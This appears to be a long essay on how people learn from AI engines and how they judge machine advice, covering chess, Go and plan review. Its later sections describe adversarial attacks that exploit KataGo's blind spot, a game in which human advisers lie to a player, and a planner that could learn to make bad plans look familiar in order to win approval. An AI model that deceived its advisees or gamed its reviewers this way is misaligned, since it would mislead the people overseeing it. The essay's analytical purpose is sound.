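Players can consult an engine at any time, so those who mean to use it only when stuck have to decide when they are stuck. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) studied this decision with logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. Each puzzle had five clues for putting six objects in order. The 124 adults worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. One group had no help in the middle phase. The other two could ask a simulated AI to reveal the correct place of one randomly chosen object, for about 1.5 cents a request in one group and 2.7 cents in the other.

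All three groups improved. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without help, by 1.66 when help was harder to get and by 1.32 when it was easier to get. This order fits the idea that easy help gets in the way of learning, but the evidence is weak, since even the largest difference between the groups could arise by chance about one time in ten. The groups were equally accurate at the end, but people with easy help were slower than those with none, taking 112 seconds a puzzle rather than 92. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did, which makes any effect of having it available harder to detect.

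Wu and colleagues found a clearer pattern in when people asked for help. They measured how much of the time on each puzzle a person spent working before the first request. An extra minute, out of the 20 available, was associated with 1.5 percent higher accuracy and 2.5 percent faster answers on the final test. The number of requests did not predict performance once the researchers had allowed for initial ability. For a chess player, this would mean that looking at the engine ten times after a serious attempt does less harm than looking once straight away. But the researchers did not assign people to wait, and those who enjoy puzzles may both wait longer and learn faster. The measure also excludes the thinking people did after their first request, when they still had five objects to place.

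The content of the help matters as well as its timing. Wu and colleagues cite a chess study by Poulidis and colleagues in which the effects of AI help depended on whether it prescribed a move or only directed the player's attention. An alert that a position deserves more thought leaves the player to find the move, which seems like the better way to learn.

However, experience in medicine suggests that alerts can also weaken skills. Scientific American describes a study of Polish doctors who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies and who began using an AI system that marks possible precancerous growths on the screen. Before they had the system, they found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it, according to Yao. The study compared two periods, so the patients or the workload may have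 changed too. Still, a system that only directs doctors' attention could weaken their skill, because noticing the growth is a large part of it.

Chess players also need to notice things without help, because nobody tells them during a game that there is a sacrifice to find. A player who studies only puzzles or positions that an engine has flagged gets good practice at finding the move but little at realising that there is one. It is therefore worth asking which part of the skill a form of help takes over, and whether the player can already do that part.

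### Predicting the engine's move

A player who writes down a move before looking at the engine's can't pretend afterwards to have seen the engine's move all along. *Explicitly predicting outcomes enhances learning of expectancy-violating information* tested this kind of commitment in two experiments with numerical facts. People either predicted each figure before seeing it or said afterwards what they would have expected. Predicting first improved their memory for the most unexpected facts, probably because a wrong prediction makes the right answer more surprising and people pay more attention to what surprises them.

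Writing down a prediction first suits engine study because computer moves tend to surprise even strong players. Without a written prediction, such a move can soon seem natural, as it did to the amateur Go players who checked suspicious games with their own engines.

But the experiments measured memory for isolated facts. A player who predicts 1.Nc7+ in the puzzle from Chandler's book and then sees 1.Qxd5 will probably remember the queen sacrifice better, but may still play it when the pawn is on e6. Prediction alone could just make rote imitation more reliable. It is probably more useful for showing the player which moves need explaining, since there is little to study if they already had the right move for the right reason.

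Trying a problem before getting help is not always best. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz discusses a randomised trial in which law students used AI to bring together legal materials, apply rules and revise their analysis. Students who used it early did better later, even without it, which surprised the researchers. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) cautions that the tasks were more structured than many real ones. The AI may have given the students a clear account of the law to reason from, and a chess beginner could need something similar. Someone who has never seen a fork can only guess at Qxd5, and will learn more by seeing a few forks first.

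### Explaining the move

Educational psychologists use the term self-explanation for reasons that learners work out for themselves while studying. In *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism*, Bichler, Stadler and colleagues (2026) analysed the written explanations of 115 university students who had worked on six open-ended statistics problems. About half also had worked examples, which set out a solution step by step. Trained raters gave credit when a student used details of the case to justify a statistical claim. The worked examples helped partly by improving students' explanations, and this mattered most for those who knew less or had a smaller working memory.

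An earlier study by the same group found no such route, so the result is still uncertain. Because all the students had to write explanations, the study can't show how much they would have learned from the examples without writing. The raters' standard is still useful for chess. Under it, "The queen sacrifice makes the knight more active" would get no credit because it could apply to almost any position, unlike "It removes one guard of c7 and draws the other away," which describes the position at hand.

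Explaining the move that the player wrongly preferred is also worthwhile. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) compared studies in which people learned from incorrect solutions, and found that they learned more when the error was explained, either by the learner or by the teaching material. The meta-analysis covers 42 papers, so this finding is better established than most of those here. It supports asking why 1.Nc7+ fails as well as why 1.Qxd5 works. It doesn't settle whether players should work out the reason themselves or get it from a coach.

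A software experiment by Shen and Tamkin offers evidence on learning from an AI that gives reasons. As Yao summarises it, developers who learned a new programming library with AI scored lower on a quiz, on average, than those who learned without it. Within the AI group, developers who asked for explanations still learned the library, while those who had the AI write or fix their code scored far lower. Again, people chose how to use the help, so the more curious developers may have asked better questions.

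In chess, a reason supplied by a language model may also be false, and an explanation can make people more willing to accept bad advice. A player who has been told that Qxd5 works because of c7 should move the pawn to e6 and work out what happens before asking the engine. This check takes a minute, and a wrong explanation will often fail it.

### Playing against the machine

Players practised against computers long before they took advice from them. Yao summarises a study by Gaessler and Piezunka, who found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. Under the usual rating formula, a player who gains 11 points on an equal opponent can expect to score

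1 / (1 + 10^(−11/400)) = 0.516,

or 51.6 percent instead of 50. That is a small gain, but it would matter if it continued for several years. Most of it went to lower-rated players, and players at world-championship level did not improve.

A player facing a computer opponent has to choose every move without advice, before seeing the reply, and then play on from the position that results. This gives the player practice in prediction, in exactly the positions that their own mistakes lead to. The kart in the driving experiment needed the same kind of practice. Yao compares playing against a computer to AI use that keeps the learner working, because the machine replaces the opponent and not the player's own effort. However, the computer gives no reasons for its moves, so a player who loses knows only that something went wrong.

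The results for top players are hard to interpret. Before Deep Blue, chess computers may have been too weak to teach them anything. These players also had strong human opponents and coaches, while an amateur in a small town may have had neither. And ratings are relative, so if all the leading players trained with computers and improved together, their ratings would not show it. The results therefore don't rule out that elite players can learn from playing a machine far stronger than they are.

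An AI can also comment on a person's attempts without making any of its own. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic conversation while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures, a gain several times as large as the loss in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A chess player who has an engine review a finished game gets roughly the same kind of help, although conversation and chess are very different skills.

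### Do experts learn in the same way?

Most of the people in these experiments were pupils, students or paid volunteers learning something simple. The results may not carry over to experts, because teaching research has found that support that helps beginners often hinders people who know more, a pattern called the expertise reversal effect. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while those with more prior knowledge did better with less, by 0.428.

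In this research, "more prior knowledge" rarely means mastery. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) tested 93 students, and its "experts" were those who had read an introduction to statistics with extra examples and illustrations. Adding explanations to the lesson produced the reversal on a test of transfer but not on a test of memory. This is useful evidence that explanations affect understanding and recall differently, but we can infer very little from it about someone who has played chess for twenty years.

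Prior knowledge is also specific to particular ideas. A grandmaster knows a great deal about chess but may know almost nothing about why AlphaZero's bishop went to g5 and back. For that move the grandmaster is partly a beginner, and experience may suggest explanations that are plausible but wrong. So experts may need little support with familiar moves and a lot with computer moves. Bichler and colleagues' result would then be less discouraging for experts than it looks, since the students who gained least through better explanations were the ones who knew most about the specific material they were studying.

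A trial with patent lawyers tests more directly what experienced people learn. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, by the MIT economist David Autor and a co-author, describes the trial, which enrolled 133 lawyers at 11 American firms. Two-thirds of them got an AI drafting assistant, according to Lichtenberg's *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (2026). After 90 days, their drafts scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than those of the other lawyers. Everyone then reviewed a patent application without AI. Among lawyers with at least seven years' experience, those who had used the assistant scored 0.45 standard deviations higher, according to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the trial. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, but more of them scored well and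 more scored poorly.

Autor told Lichtenberg that only people who "already had foundational mental models" had improved their underlying skills. This may well be right, but the same Korean summary notes that only 24 juniors took the test without AI, and seven of them were in the control group. Comparing 17 people with seven gives a standard error of about

√(1/17 + 1/7) = 0.45

standard deviations, which is as large as the senior lawyers' entire gain. The juniors could have gained as much as the seniors, or lost as much, and the trial would have had trouble telling. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, adds that only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed everything and that Google funded the work. The gain among senior lawyers is therefore more credible than the contrast with juniors. It is encouraging for grandmasters, because it shows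 that experienced people can use an AI for months and do better without it afterwards.

Competitive programmers are closer to chess professionals, since they train for contests that forbid AI. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site, from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for likely traces of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among ordinary users, those with stronger traces after the release of ChatGPT had slightly smaller rating gains, by about 6 percent of the average gain. Among users who had reached the elite contests, the relationship was smaller and consistent with chance. Among users who had started in the AI era and reached the main university contest, a larger shift towards these traces was associated with somewhat better team results.

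Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds let through people who use AI to support their practice and stop those who use it to avoid practising. But a programmer who is simply improving will also solve more problems at the first attempt, which would produce the same pattern among elite users without AI. Expertise doesn't guarantee protection. The Polish doctors, for example, were more experienced than most of the lawyers and used their system for only three months.

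### A routine for studying with an engine

The evidence supports a routine in which the player does most of the work before turning on the engine. A good starting point is a position from the player's own games, with no hint of whether it contains anything special. With the engine off, the player chooses a move and writes it down with the reason and the expected reply. The player spends a fixed minimum time on this, because people are poor judges of when they are stuck.

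The player then asks the engine only how much the chosen move loses. If it loses the equivalent of three pawns, the player studies the position again before the engine shows the better move. This step works like the hints in the Turkish school, so it should preserve the player's practice at finding moves, though the pupils' results give no reason to expect more learning than from solving the position alone. It helps an expert because some engine ideas are too strange to find alone, and a hint at least shows that one exists.

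After the engine shows the better move, the player explains what it achieves that the first choice did not, naming squares and pieces. The player then changes one feature of the position and predicts whether the move still works, which the engine can check immediately. None of the experiments above tested this prediction step. It follows from what it means to understand a move, and it makes a false explanation easier to catch, but whether it improves play is unknown. A beginner should probably study some solved examples of the idea first.

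The whole routine might take 15 minutes for one position. A player could look at 30 engine moves in that time, and the Go professionals may have improved partly by seeing a huge number of good moves. The extra effort is therefore worthwhile only if players learn more per hour, and most of these experiments did not compare study methods on that basis.

A player could test the routine by randomly sorting positions into two piles and giving each pile the same total study time. The player would use the routine on one pile and only read the engine's answers for the other, then some weeks later try new positions based on the same ideas without help. If the routine raised the success rate from 25 to 46 percent, the size of the change in the grandmaster study, about 80 test positions for each method would give a four in five chance of detecting it. That is a lot for one person, but a chess school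 with 20 students could collect the results in an afternoon.

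## Experiments on people judging a machine's advice

A player studying with Stockfish can assume that its moves are good and only has to learn from them. People who take advice from less reliable programs also have to decide when to reject it. One way to help them is to have the program explain its advice, so that they can see when its reasons are bad. Researchers have tested this mostly on quick judgements, such as whether a review is favourable.

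### Explanations make people agree

In earlier experiments that found explanations made people more accurate, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made them agree with it more often would have raised their scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing examples on which the AI and unaided people did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online and kept about 100 in each condition. Participants judged 50 reviews of beers or books, or answered 20 reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The AI got 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the questions right.

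Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that favoured the AI's answer. For the law school questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences that one of the researchers prepared from a textbook. The researcher also made up equally confident arguments for the wrong options.

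On the beer reviews, people scored 82 percent alone, 89 percent when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw an explanation. People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but the researchers detected no further gain from the explanations. The other two tasks gave the same result.

The averages hide two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by a points in the first case and lowers it by b points in the second. The overall change on the reviews is then

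0.84a − 0.16b,

so a gain of 2 points when the AI is right cancels a loss of about 10 when it is wrong. An average score is therefore a poor measure of whether people can catch mistakes.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw explanations did about 5 percent better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of these mistakes were on reviews that unaided people found easy, and participants may have learned to trust the AI less after seeing a few obvious errors. The law school questions were at the other extreme, because participants had to find the flaw in an argument written to sound convincing. That is still a reasonable test of explanations, since a language model can write such an argument for any answer.

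### Explanations that people can check

Two of the researchers on that study later proposed a reason for the result. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it lets the person check the answer. Its main example is a maze. An AI says there is a way through, and the person can either believe it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall.

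Even a bad adviser is useful when people can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80 percent of images correctly and has an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, and otherwise works alone, the expected accuracy is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82.

Highlighted words in a review don't allow this kind of check. A review can praise a film's special effects at length and still conclude that the film was terrible, so an AI could highlight real praise and wrongly call the review positive.

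A chess engine's principal variation lets a player check its advice only partly. A player can follow 1.Qxd5 Qxd5 2.Nc7+ and confirm that the knight forks the king and queen. But the engine recommended Qxd5 as the best move, and one line can't confirm that. Fok and Weld discuss a similar case, a maze with three exits in which the AI identifies the nearest exit and draws the path to it. They expect this to help little, because the person would still have to find the shortest paths to the other two exits. They did not test this prediction, but it supports asking an engine for lines after the tempting alternatives as well as after its own choice.

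To support their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published studies. In 21 of them, people could not use the AI's explanation to check its answer, and people and AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In five, people could check the answer, and the combination did better than either alone. In the remaining three, the combination did better with or without explanations. The theory fits these results well, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable after the results were known. One of the five successes, a study of a quiz game, also appears in Bansal and colleagues' list of studies where the AI would have done better alone.

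### When people improve on the AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone examined the same comparison across many more studies. Their 2024 review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In October 2026 they published a second analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, limited to generative AI and covering 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations:

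| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helps people, but on average the person or the AI, whichever was stronger, would have done better alone than the two did together. Comparing the pair with its stronger member is slightly unfair to the pair, because whichever side scored higher in an experiment may have been lucky. The comparison also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis, since few of those experiments tested the AI alone.

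The 2024 review found that when people were better than the AI at a task, the two together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One of the studies used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. People scored 81 percent alone at identifying birds and 90 percent with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews they scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, less than the 73 percent they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

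Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 review. In the 2026 analysis, they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This doesn't necessarily mean that people used the explanations to judge the advice. If the AI is usually better than the person, explanations that just make people agree with it will produce the same gain. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the 2026 analysis as exploratory. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

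Like the people judging hotel reviews, a chess player using Stockfish gets advice from a machine that is better at the task, but Stockfish's advantage is much larger. Fok and Weld argue that people should defer when they expect the AI to do better, even if a particular answer later turns out to be wrong. By that standard, a grandmaster who wants the best move should almost always accept the engine's, and should reject it only with a specific reason to think the position is an exception.

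### Choosing among advisers who lie

The AI in these experiments made mistakes, but nobody had designed it to mislead. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal game in which some of the advisers were trying to make the player lose. The aim was to imitate the situation of a person who takes advice from several AIs without knowing which are honest.

Alex, rated very roughly 800 to 900, played White against a chess program that Zane, one of the advisers, put at 1200 to 1300. Three people rated about 1500 to 1600 advised Alex in a group chat. Zane was honest, while Adam and Aphyer were lying. The advisers could give reasons and argue with one another, and the game took about two and a half hours. Rated 400 points below the program, Alex would normally expect to win about one game in eleven.

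Alex won, but afterwards gave a 70 percent probability that Aphyer was the honest adviser. Aphyer had mostly suggested good moves to build trust and planned to cheat later, but the program blundered and the game ended before he could. On move 21, Zane recommended moving the queen to d5. Aphyer also thought this was the best move, so he made up a warning that the queen would be trapped there. Alex believed him and played a quieter move. An engine later showed that the danger was real, so the lie had saved Alex from a possibly losing mistake. Alex later rejected another of Zane's suggestions, a pawn push that would have won easily, because it looked suspicious.

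Alex concentrated on judging the moves instead of testing the advisers, and found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one. This probably helped because most of the advice was good. It would have been less useful against an adviser whose bad moves looked good to a player of Alex's strength.

Zane organised only one more game. The player, Max, was new to chess and had advisers rated about 1900, again one honest and two lying. He was sure that one of the liars was lying, and picked out the other with 90 percent confidence once he learned there were two. But he still lost. Short of time, he followed a liar's advice to take a rook, although the honest adviser insisted it was a terrible blunder, and White captured his queen.

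One win and one loss are compatible with any success rate from about 1 to 99 percent. The games are more useful as examples of how judging an adviser differs from judging a move. Alex trusted the wrong person and won, while Max identified the liars and lost. The gap in skill between player and advisers was also wider in the second game, and the advisers could hardly discuss anything beyond a move or two, so they had to argue from general principles. This made it harder for the honest adviser to justify his suggestions against the liars'.

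### KataGo's blind spot

The best example of a person catching a much stronger program's mistake comes from Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the attacker, to beat KataGo, the engine that many professionals study with. The attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained only on its own side of the games, so it learned whatever worked against this one opponent.

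The first version of the attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer rules in use. This worked only when KataGo did little or no search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and retrained the attacker. The new version won 97 percent of its games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps a move, at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. With ten million steps, which can take more than an hour a move, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

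The attacker beat KataGo by creating a kind of position that KataGo misjudges. It is otherwise a weak player. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it, and it reached only a beginner's rank on a public server.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A surrounded group can survive if it encloses two separate empty spaces that the opponent can't fill. The attack begins with a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up to form a ring. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside, trapping it between the small group and the outer one. If KataGo doesn't respond in time, the attacker fills the remaining empty points and captures the whole ring. The attacker also needs enough territory elsewhere for this capture to win the game.

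In one game, the attacker started the inner group on move 20 and began to surround the ring on move 74. KataGo could have saved its stones with a simple move at any time until move 189, and the researchers think a player with only a few months' experience might have found one. In games like this, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search was not a practical remedy, since in five positions from other games KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion search steps.

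Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to play the same way without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on the KGS Go server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat KataGo itself and another engine, Leela Zero, when each searched 100,000 steps a move.

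Pelrine's wins are a successful test of transfer. He played new games against engines that the attacker had not trained on, and the games did not follow any sequence he could have memorised. The attacker itself won only 6 percent of its games against Leela Zero. Pelrine already played Go well, so he could adjust when an opponent replied differently and hold enough of the board elsewhere. But he had learned a way to beat these engines, and his wins don't show that he got any better at ordinary Go.

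### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 percent of its games against a repaired version with 4,096 search steps, using a slightly different form of the same attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested KataGo's continuing repairs and two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. KataGo's creator, David Wu, had suggested that its network judges whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on larger groups, and the transformer processes the board differently. They then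 trained new attackers against each program, which searched 65,536 steps a move:

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo's own repairs, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers won by capturing rings of stones. The vision transformer is weaker than KataGo, so its defeat is less striking, but it suggests that the type of network is unlikely to be the cause of the weakness. The repairs made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that one attacker's success rate against the December 2023 version of KataGo fell from 65 to 27 percent when KataGo's search rose from 4,096 steps to 65,536. Another attacker found a separate weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, but that attack also worked less well against deeper search.

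Like a chess player with a large file of preparation, the repaired programs reliably beat the attacks they were trained on but lose to a ring with a different shape or a different group inside it. According to Tseng and colleagues, a human hardly notices these differences and finds every version about equally easy to defend against. The engine has learned only examples of a general idea that humans, though weaker players, understand.

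### An idea compared with an explanation

Pelrine knew far more about Go than Bansal and colleagues' participants knew about law school questions, and he had much longer to study. His success therefore can't show that learning an idea is generally better than reading an explanation. Another difference is that the explanations in that experiment gave reasons to accept the AI's answer, while the idea of the ring let Pelrine recognize when KataGo's answer would be wrong. He could check the board for those conditions, then test his judgment by playing on and capturing the stones, regardless of KataGo's estimate.

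His task was easier, though, because he created the position himself. Someone judging KataGo's estimate in another person's game would have to notice the ring and work out whether it was in danger. Some rings are safe, and a person who had learned only to distrust them would reject good estimates too. A fair test would mix safe and doomed rings, show KataGo's win rate for each, and count how often people accepted bad estimates or rejected good ones. Neither team reports such a test.

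Pelrine also did not discover the weakness. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited it in this way before their attacking program did. Professionals who studied KataGo's recommendations were unlikely to come across the weakness, because an engine that misses a capture won't include it in the lines it shows. Finding the weakness took another program and about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Once people had seen the idea, Go players online developed it themselves and found further arrangements of the ring that fooled KataGo, which its developers added to the training positions.

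## What a reviewer must understand to judge an AI's plan

Pelrine could test his judgment of KataGo by finishing the game. A reviewer who has to approve an AI's plan for a factory or a new drug rarely has such a test, because the only complete one is to carry out the plan. The reviewer has to judge the plan beforehand, and may know much less about the subject than the AI.

Drexler, a researcher at the University of Oxford, describes an "open agency model" that depends on such judgments. People give a goal to several AI models, which propose competing plans. Other AI systems act as critics and help people choose among the plans. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while independent monitoring shows whether the plan needs changing. The alternative is a single AI agent that forms a plan internally and acts on it before anyone else sees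 it.

Drexler divides roles, not abilities, so the same very capable model could fill several roles. He suggests that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". That rule would reject some good plans, since AlphaZero might have struggled to justify moving its bishop to g5 and back, and it would let through bad plans with fluent explanations. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* objects that a system can drift in an unwanted direction even if all its parts behave well, as a company of decent people can. A reviewer who approves plans one at a time could easily miss such drift.

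The model does not specify how much the people in it need to understand. A reviewer who accepts whatever the AI critics recommend is still deferring to a machine.

### The case for deference

When a planner is far stronger than its reviewer, the planner is usually right when they disagree, so most of the reviewer's rejections are mistakes. The history of human-engine chess teams mostly supports this.

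In the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, players could use any computer help they liked. Two amateurs with three computers won a 2005 event against grandmasters who also had engines. In an essay quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)*, Kasparov attributes their win to their skill at getting the computers to look deeply into positions. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared 850 performances by freestyle entrants with 849 by engines alone from the same years, using a stronger engine from 2013 as the judge. The freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for matching the judge's moves, but their average error was slightly higher than the engines'. Many of the engines had more time per game, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the teams, but the teams' advantage was already hard to see in the quality of their moves.

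Wins have become rarer in correspondence chess, in which players have days to think and may use engines, and strong events now sometimes end without one. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning the 32nd world championship with two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. The winner of the fifth championship had 12 more wins than losses.

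Edwards had once found a better move than the engines did because he understood the position. In that earlier game, they recommended castling on move 21, which kept an extra pawn. He saw that Black could then block White's pawns on the dark squares and draw, so he moved a rook instead and reached an endgame he could win. In the championship final he tried another long plan, to lure one of Black's pawns forward. The first part took 37 moves, and the next would have needed more than 50 without a capture or pawn move, which lets the opponent claim a draw. He changed course and the game was drawn. People may still contribute despite these results. Both players have engines, and if good play by both sides leads to a draw, even a useful human idea may not change the score.

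Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, simulated such teams to find out when overriding a partner helps. They paired a program that imitates human players rated 1900 with a neural network that had learned chess by playing itself. Whenever the two disagreed, a third program chose between their moves. In a team of near equals, the members averaged 0.40 and 0.35 points a game alone. With Stockfish choosing, the team averaged at most 0.50, although Stockfish would have averaged 0.94 playing alone. Stockfish judged each move as if it would also play the moves that followed, the same error that makes move A look better than move B to a player who can't find the follow-ups. When a program trained on the results of the team's own games chose instead, the average rose to 0.54.

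The researchers then made the neural network stronger. In the two most unequal teams, neither way of choosing beat the network playing alone. A program that could simulate the rest of the game still gained a lot by choosing the weaker player's move in a few positions where the choice mattered most. Some overrides are therefore useful, but a reviewer who can't simulate the rest of the game will struggle to find them and may do better to defer.

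No people took part in these games, and direct evidence is scarce. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) reports that only seven of 84 recent chess studies measured how well people and machines complement each other, and none of the seven involved language models.

### What a reviewer's mistakes cost

Review can be worthwhile even if most rejections are mistakes, because a bad plan can do more harm than a good plan does good. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 plans, of which 50 are bad. One reviewer approves plans that resemble past recommendations. Another understands the plans. The figures are invented:

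| Reviewer relies on | Bad plans rejected | Good plans rejected | Rejections that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to past plans | 5 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 79% |
| Understanding | 30 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 56% |

Let B be the cost of carrying out a bad plan and G the cost of losing a good one. Compared with approving everything, the first reviewer saves 5B and loses 19G, so this review is worth having only if

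B > (19/5) × G = 3.8G.

For the second reviewer, the condition is

B > (38/30) × G ≈ 1.27G.

The reviewer who understands the plans rejects twice as many good ones as the first reviewer, and most of the plans this reviewer rejects are good. The review is still worthwhile if a bad plan does only about a quarter more harm than losing a good one. Replacing the first reviewer with the second stops 25 more bad plans and loses 19 more good ones, which is an improvement whenever a bad plan does more than 0.76 times as much harm as losing a good one.

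Even the second reviewer is not good enough when a bad plan would be catastrophic. This reviewer approves 20 bad plans along with 912 good ones, so rejecting every plan would be better if B were more than about 46 times G.

Deferring to the planner makes more sense as the planner improves. If only five plans in 1,000 were bad and both reviewers kept the same error rates, the first reviewer would be worth having only if B were at least about 40 times G, and the second only if it were at least about 13 times G. But the remaining bad plans might be more harmful, because people tend to give a better planner more important work.

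The calculation leaves out the reviewers' time. It also treats a rejected plan as lost, but a planner could often answer questions and submit the plan again. That would lower G and favour review. But the first reviewer catches five bad plans only because they look unusual. If the planner is rewarded for approval in training, it may learn to make bad plans look familiar. This reviewer would then catch none of them and still reject some good ones.

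### Which review tasks need understanding

Reviewing a plan can involve several tasks, and the Qxd5 puzzle has a counterpart for each:

| Task | In the puzzle | Is conceptual understanding needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a familiar plan | Remembering that Qxd5 solves this diagram | No |
| Checking a step | Confirming that a knight on c7 attacks the king and queen | No |
| Predicting consequences | Working out what happens after 1...e6 | Sometimes |
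| Seeing when the plan would fail | Realising that a pawn on e6 makes Qxd5 a blunder | Usually |
| Judging the aim | Deciding whether White should be trying to win | Yes, along with a view of what people want |

Suppose an AI proposes to shorten a hospital's waiting list by opening its operating theatres at weekends. A reviewer may recognise the plan as similar to one that worked at another hospital, but if that hospital had spare staff, its success is weak evidence that this plan will work. The reviewer needs only arithmetic to check that the new hours allow 40 more operations a week. The reviewer could also predict how quickly the list will shrink, without understanding why, by using a simulation that covers conditions like this hospital's.

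Seeing when the plan would fail is harder. If the same surgeons have to cover the weekend, the hospital may cancel operations on Mondays. A reviewer who understands that the plan depends on spare staff will ask about this even if the proposal doesn't mention it. A checklist could include the question only if somebody had already thought of it. A reviewer with a long enough checklist might judge ordinary plans as well as one who understands them, but would be most likely to fail on unusual plans.

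To judge the plan's aim, a reviewer must understand what the plan will do to people and have a view about which effects are good. The hospital could also shorten its list by removing patients who miss one telephone call. That plan might work as promised, but hardly anyone who wanted a shorter list would want it shortened that way. A reviewer could learn to predict the planner's recommendations and still not know whether it is pursuing the right aim.

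### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can be certain that an AI's work is correct without understanding it. Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, check every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem is true, however strange the argument. The reviewer still must check that the formal statement means what people think it means, but that is usually much easier than following the proof.

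Understanding an AI's result can help people improve it, as a recent case shows. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. One of these problems is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and the new one takes about n^1.9992. An internal Anthropic model found the central algorithm with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then worked to understand it, simplified and strengthened it, and wrote the paper. Another Anthropic model later checked the main results in Lean.

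The algorithm multiplies two large tables of numbers when only some entries of the answer are needed. A standard method breaks the task into a branching tree of smaller multiplications and computes every entry. The new algorithm skips the branches that no wanted entry uses. This works because the wanted entries share most of their branches, which depends on the particular formula used to break up the task. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed. Their explanation covers both why the algorithm works and why an apparently similar one might not. Changing the pawn in the chess puzzle tests for the same kind of understanding.

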